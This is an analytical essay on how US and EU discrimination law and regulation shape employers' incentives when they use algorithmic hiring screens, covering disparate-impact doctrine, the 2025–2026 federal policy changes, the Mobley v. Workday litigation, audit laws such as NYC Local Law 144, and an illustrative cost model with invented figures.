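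In firms where people stay longer, a screen takes years to change the makeup of the workforce. Suppose women are 30% of a firm's staff, the firm replaces 15% of its staff each year, and a new screen raises women's share of hires from 30% to 40%. If men and women leave at the same rate, women will make up 31.5% of staff after one year and about 36% after five. A study that measured the workforce after one year could easily miss the change.

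US companies with at least 100 employees report the demographic make-up of their staff to the government each year. If vendors or employers disclosed when firms adopted screens, researchers could match those dates to the reports. They would still have to separate the effect of the screen from the effects of other changes, since a firm that buys new hiring software may also advertise in new places or set diversity targets. This is easier when a company introduces a screen at one site after another, as the retailer did, because its other policies are more likely to be the same at every site.

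## How law and regulation change the employer's incentive

United States law gives employers two opposing incentives over who they hire. An employer whose screen rejects too many members of one group risks a claim for adverse impact, but correcting the imbalance by treating applicants differently by race or sex risks a claim for intentional discrimination. Since 2025 the federal government has reduced the legal risk from adverse impact and increased the risk from intentional discrimination, while several states have tried to keep the adverse impact risk where it was. Most of the newer laws written for AI instead penalise employers for failing to test or disclose, whatever the test finds.

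### Two liabilities that pull in opposite directions

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination in employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a power company that required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job. The Court held that they broke the law even without an intent to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability. Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, and a claim now has three steps:

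1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes adverse impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less adverse impact.

A low impact ratio therefore requires the employer to defend the screen, but it is not unlawful in itself. The defense is easier if the employer has evidence that scores predict performance.

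Title VII also forbids employers to treat an applicant worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 specifically bars them from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on any of those grounds. Congress was reacting to "race-norming", in which public employment offices ranked job-seekers only against others of the same race. In *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed a narrow exception to the general ban for some voluntary affirmative-action plans. Such plans had to be temporary and flexible, and had to address past discrimination or an imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

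A successful adverse-impact claim under Title VII can result in back pay and an order to change the practice, while a successful claim of intentional discrimination can also result in compensatory and punitive damages. An adverse-impact case can still cost the employer more, because a single screen may have rejected thousands of people.

### Which screening designs the law threatens

Most of the designs in the earlier simulations reduce one legal risk by increasing the other.

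| Design | Risk of an adverse-impact claim | Risk of an intentional-discrimination claim |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs for each group | Low if they equalise selection rates | High, because the 1991 Act names the practice |
| Equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist | Can shift to the larger group | High if the screen takes lower-scoring applicants because of their sex |
| Exploration without race or sex as inputs | Depends on who looks unusual to the model | Low if the aim is better hires, disputed if the aim is diversity |
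| Choosing the least discriminatory of several accurate models | Lower | Probably low before use, higher after results are known |

If an employer persuaded a court that a résumé score is not a "test", the ban on separate cut-offs wouldn't cover it, but the general ban on treating people differently by race or sex would still apply.

Equal shortlists can expose employers to discrimination claims, even though, unlike hiring quotas, they leave the manager free to hire anyone on the list. In the earlier pool of 700 men and 300 women, a list of 50 men and 50 women gives men an impact ratio of 0.43. A man who scored above the women's cut-off but below the men's could argue that he was denied an interview because of his sex. In March 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, listed selection for interviews among the decisions in which a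 diversity programme can discriminate unlawfully. Later that year, in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups need no more evidence than anyone else to bring a claim.

A screen that explores without using race or sex as inputs can still have an impact ratio below four-fifths. In Li and colleagues' simulation, such a screen selected white applicants at roughly 0.73 times the rate of Asian applicants, judging by each group's share of applicants and of those selected. It was still much more balanced than the company's recruiters, who had selected Black and Hispanic applicants at about 0.6 times the rate of white applicants, or supervised learning, which would have lowered that ratio to about 0.2.

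In a search for a less discriminatory model, an employer trains many models, discards those that predict poorly and picks the one with the least adverse impact from the rest. This can work because models with nearly the same accuracy often rank borderline applicants differently. The third step of an adverse-impact claim gives the employer a reason to search, since a plaintiff may find the better model first, but less reason to accept a model that predicts less accurately. In De Corte and colleagues' example, even a modest rise in the impact ratio lowered expected performance, so an employer that could not improve one without worsening the other could deny that the alternative was equally effective. An employer with badly chosen weights could not make that argument, because other weights would improve both the impact ratio and expected performance.

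An employer's legal risk also depends on when it changes a screen. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates had outscored the others. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for adverse impact. The Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. A vendor that constrains a model before releasing it, as pymetrics did, is therefore safer than an employer that replaces a model after seeing who failed, which is closer to what New Haven did. This distinction is hard to apply to software that retrains every week, because each set of results is used to design the next model.

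### What the federal government has changed since 2025

From 1965, Executive Order 11246 required federal contractors to take affirmative action. Larger contractors had to compare their staff with the qualified workers available, set goals where a group was under-represented, and show good-faith efforts to meet them. These goals were not supposed to be quotas, but they gave contractors a reason to give diversity some weight even if nobody had sued them.

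President Trump revoked that order on 21 January 2025 through Executive Order 14173. Contractors must now certify that they run no diversity programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. The new order ties this certification to the False Claims Act, under which a contractor that certifies falsely can owe three times the government's losses. The change therefore removed a reward for diversity and made unlawful preferences more expensive.

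In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to stop, as far as the law allows, enforcing adverse-impact liability. The EEOC then planned to close, by 30 September 2025, almost all pending charges based only on adverse impact, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*.

The largest step came on 9 June 2026, in a memo from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concludes that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional and changes each step of a claim:

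- The applicant must show, from the first filing onwards, that the practice itself caused the gap.
- The employer need only show that the practice is a rational or helpful way of serving a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures count as job-related unless there is no plausible link to the job.
- The applicant must prove that an alternative would work equally well, including on cost. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

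The second change matters most for screens. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, call for employers to validate any procedure with adverse impact. The memo counts 34 "essential" documentation items for one type of validation study alone and calls the requirement unlawful. An employer following the memo could defend a résumé model by explaining why its inputs seem relevant, without measuring whether its scores predict anything.

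The memo does not address age discrimination, which falls under a different statute. It also rejects diversity as a business necessity, so an employer could not cite diversity to defend a screen against a claim from another group.

Other agencies have followed. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action at the end of June 2026, and that employers can no longer defend a plan by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines themselves.

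The EEOC also plans to end the annual reports in which employers state the race and sex of their staff, according to the National Law Review.

### The case for and against the memo

The memo's main argument is that because almost every hiring procedure has adverse impact on some group, an employer that fears liability will monitor its hiring numbers and choose by race to avoid disparities. The government may not require private employers to discriminate, and the memo argues that it may not pressure them to do so either. New Haven's decision to discard its exam is the leading example. The memo also relies on a Title VII clause stating that employers need not give preferential treatment to correct an imbalance, and on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court interpreted a voting-rights law to cover only results that strongly suggest intent.

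Former EEOC leaders published a rebuttal on 1 July 2026, summarised by Husch Blackwell. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also covered practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities, even without a discriminatory motive. They argue that the memo relies on a concurring opinion in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts, and that the memo contains no evidence that employers respond to adverse-impact law by adopting racial preferences. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) adds that the new standards would make it easier to exclude capable workers.

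The incentive argument has some merit, because an employer just below the four-fifths threshold can reach it most easily by lowering one group's cut-off. But that method is illegal, and the third step of an adverse-impact claim gives employers a reason to look for a better screen instead. Neither side has produced data on how employers divide between these two responses.

The memo's proposal also goes further than the problem it identifies requires. If the worry is that employers hire by race to avoid lawsuits, a clear safe harbour for screens that predict performance would remove much of the pressure to do so. The memo instead protects screens that nobody has checked. It also requires applicants to prove that an alternative would be equally accurate, though usually only the vendor and the employer have the data needed to test one.

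An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel guides federal agencies but does not bind courts or amend Title VII, and rejected applicants can still sue. In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, said in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that adverse-impact liability remains lawful and that they will enforce it. An employer with staff in those states therefore cannot treat the federal position as permission to ignore adverse impact.

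The conflict leaves employers unsure whether to test their screens at all. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the memo complicates this decision. If a test finds adverse impact and the employer does nothing, rejected applicants can use the result as evidence. If the employer changes the screen because of the test, applicants who lose out can use that decision as evidence under the memo's reasoning, which treats even a neutral measure as discrimination when its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

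### Mobley v. Workday

The most important lawsuit over hiring software is against a vendor rather than an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Other plaintiffs have since joined, and the case now also includes claims of sex discrimination. Workday denies all the claims and says its tools assess only qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

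No court has found that the software discriminated. The rulings so far have mainly decided which claims may continue, and at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

In July 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can face such a claim. Title VII covers employers and their agents, and Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that Workday was an agent because its customers had allegedly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The degree of automation mattered, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. A vendor that supplied only a spreadsheet would presumably not qualify as an agent. Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged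 that Workday intended its customers to use the tools in a discriminatory way. The race claim therefore depends on adverse impact, the doctrine that the federal government now wants to narrow.

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily approved a collective action alleging age discrimination, which allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join. More than 15,000 have joined. Early in 2026 she ruled that the federal age-discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported.

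Lin issued her next major ruling on 22 June 2026. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she allowed claims under California law even from people outside the state who had applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. She also let a disability claim proceed on the theory that the software uses stand-ins for illness, such as gaps in employment. According to HR Dive, one plaintiff links her rejections to patterns left by medical leave and treatment. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

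The parties now dispute whether applicants may sue as a group. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the proposed nationwide classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The company argues that the case combines three different features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. A hearing on the age collective is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

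The pymetrics records lend Workday's argument some support, since they showed that the same tool can pass the four-fifths rule for one job and fail it for another. If each employer's settings determine the result, there may be no single practice for a large class to challenge. But if applicants must sue each employer separately, few will have enough data or money to try.

Vendor liability would give vendors a reason to fix discriminatory screens. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. If a search for a less discriminatory model cost $500,000, a vendor with that many customers could recover the cost by charging each about $43, while hardly any single employer would pay for the search alone. A vendor can also compare applicants across employers and so detect gaps that are too small to detect in one firm's data. But the vendor does not control the cut-off or the hiring manager.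 Making both vendors and employers liable would give each a reason to be careful, although they would probably spend some money on contracts that shift blame.

In May 2026, a magistrate judge in the same case refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A vendor that tests through its lawyers can therefore test with less fear that the results will be used against it. But applicants, employers and researchers may never see those results.

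Applicants filed a second suit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, in California in January 2026. They argue that Eightfold's scored profiles are consumer reports, like credit reports. The suit does not allege discrimination. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) explains that if the court agrees, applicants would have a right to learn of the profile and dispute errors. This would help people of any group whom a screen rejected because of wrong data, but it would not require equal selection rates across groups.

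### Laws that require testing and disclosure

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist a hiring decision must obtain an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit must include impact ratios by race and sex, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and continue to use the tool, though potential plaintiffs would have useful evidence.

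The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The company that builds the software must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. An employer must assign competent people to that oversight and tell applicants that it is using the system. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The Act sets no minimum impact ratio. Separate EU equality laws forbid indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of adverse impact.

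Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, was closer to a liability rule. It required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and presumed they had done so if they completed assessments and disclosures. Its definition of discrimination excluded using AI solely to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or to test a system for bias. This exclusion was meant to remove the dilemma over testing, although a state cannot exempt anyone from Title VII. The legislature has since changed the law's timetable.

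California regulations in force since October 2025 instead apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated hiring decisions and require employers to keep the related records for four years. When a court considers a claim or defence, it takes into account whether the employer tested for bias. Testing therefore gives an employer some protection if it acts on the results, but may leave it worse off than before if it ignores them. A Connecticut law in effect since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills.

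### Whether rules change what employers do

A rule may achieve little when employers decide for themselves whether it covers them, as Local Law 144 shows. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no automated hiring tool, and others could say that their tool did not substantially assist the decision, a claim nobody outside the company can check. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Because employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them, the published audits are weak evidence about hiring software in general.

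An official audit later found weak enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors called the agency's approach "ineffective", citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews, as Mills recounts. The city began proactive investigations in January 2026 and has since issued its first substantial fines.

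Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for one violation that lasts a year. But if the chance of detection is 1%, the expected fine is only about $5,500, and an employer might reasonably prefer that risk to paying for an audit and publishing the result. More investigations would probably change behaviour faster than higher fines.

The best evidence that a rule can change hiring comes from the federal contractor programme. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, followed workplaces as their employers gained and lost contracts. In the five years after a workplace first came under the programme's rules, the Black share of its employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept rising at about the same pace after the employer stopped being a contractor.

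Miller argues that the effect persisted partly because employers became better at screening. An employer that must find qualified Black applicants has a reason to invest in recruiting and assessment, and it keeps the benefit of that investment after the duty ends. If the rules had only made employers accept workers they considered less productive, employers should have returned to their old habits once they could. Miller's explanation is closer to Coate and Loury's favourable outcome, in which a temporary requirement becomes unnecessary, than to their patronising one. It also fits the idea that firms learn from hiring people they used to overlook.

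Still, Miller's findings may not hold when the programme ends for everyone. The former contractors in the data worked in an economy where many other firms still had affirmative-action duties, and some may have hoped to win another contract. They also faced ordinary adverse-impact enforcement. In 2025 all contractors lost the duty at once, and a visible diversity programme has since become a legal risk. Employers may be more likely to keep investing in better assessment than to keep recruiting programmes aimed at particular groups. Researchers could check this with the annual workforce reports that Miller used, but the EEOC plans to abolish them.

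### Three legal regimes in the firm's objective

The diversity-weight model can include all these rules as costs:

value to the firm = predicted productivity + value placed on diversity − A − B − C

A is the expected cost of adverse-impact claims, B is the expected cost of claims that the firm preferred one group, and C is the expected penalty for failing to audit or disclose.

The earlier employer, whose female applicants score half a standard deviation lower than the men, would lose about $13,000 a year in productivity if it lowered women's cut-off enough to raise their impact ratio from 0.39 to 0.8. Suppose that an audit costs $10,000, and that a $40,000 search would find an equally accurate screen with a ratio of 0.8. The table below uses invented legal costs to show the total annual cost of each choice to a firm that places no value on diversity itself.

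| Regime | A | B | C | Keep the screen | Keep it and audit it | Lower the women's cut-off | Search for another screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong adverse-impact enforcement | $100,000 | $50,000 | 0 | $100,000 | $110,000 | $63,000 | **$40,000** |
| Strong enforcement against preferences | $20,000 | $150,000 | 0 | **$20,000** | $30,000 | $163,000 | $40,000 |
| Mandatory audits | $20,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 | **$30,000** | $73,000 | $50,000 |

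(Under mandatory audits, the last two choices include the cost of an audit.)

Under the first regime, which resembles federal policy before 2025, an employer gains by looking for a better screen. If no better screen existed, the employer would also be tempted to lower the women's cut-off, which is the part of the memo's argument that the model supports. Under the second, which resembles current federal policy, the employer gains by keeping its current screen. Under the third, which resembles Local Law 144 with effective enforcement, the employer gains by measuring the gap but not by closing it, unless publication raises the risk of a lawsuit or harms the firm's reputation.

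Under the second and third regimes, a search costs $20,000 more than the cheapest choice and brings in 11 more women, so a firm would search if it valued each of those hires at more than about $1,800. If courts accepted the memo's view that choosing a neutral screen for its effect on a group is itself discrimination, B would also apply to the search. Under the second regime, the firm would then search only if it valued each additional woman hired at more than about $15,500.

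A national employer that recruits in New York City faces three pressures at once: the federal government acts against hiring preferences, the state's attorney general still enforces adverse-impact law, and the city requires an audit. The design that best fits all three is a validated screen that applies the same cut-off to everyone and that the employer chose, before using it, from several equally accurate options. It is also the most expensive design to build, so large employers and vendors are much more likely to adopt it than small firms.
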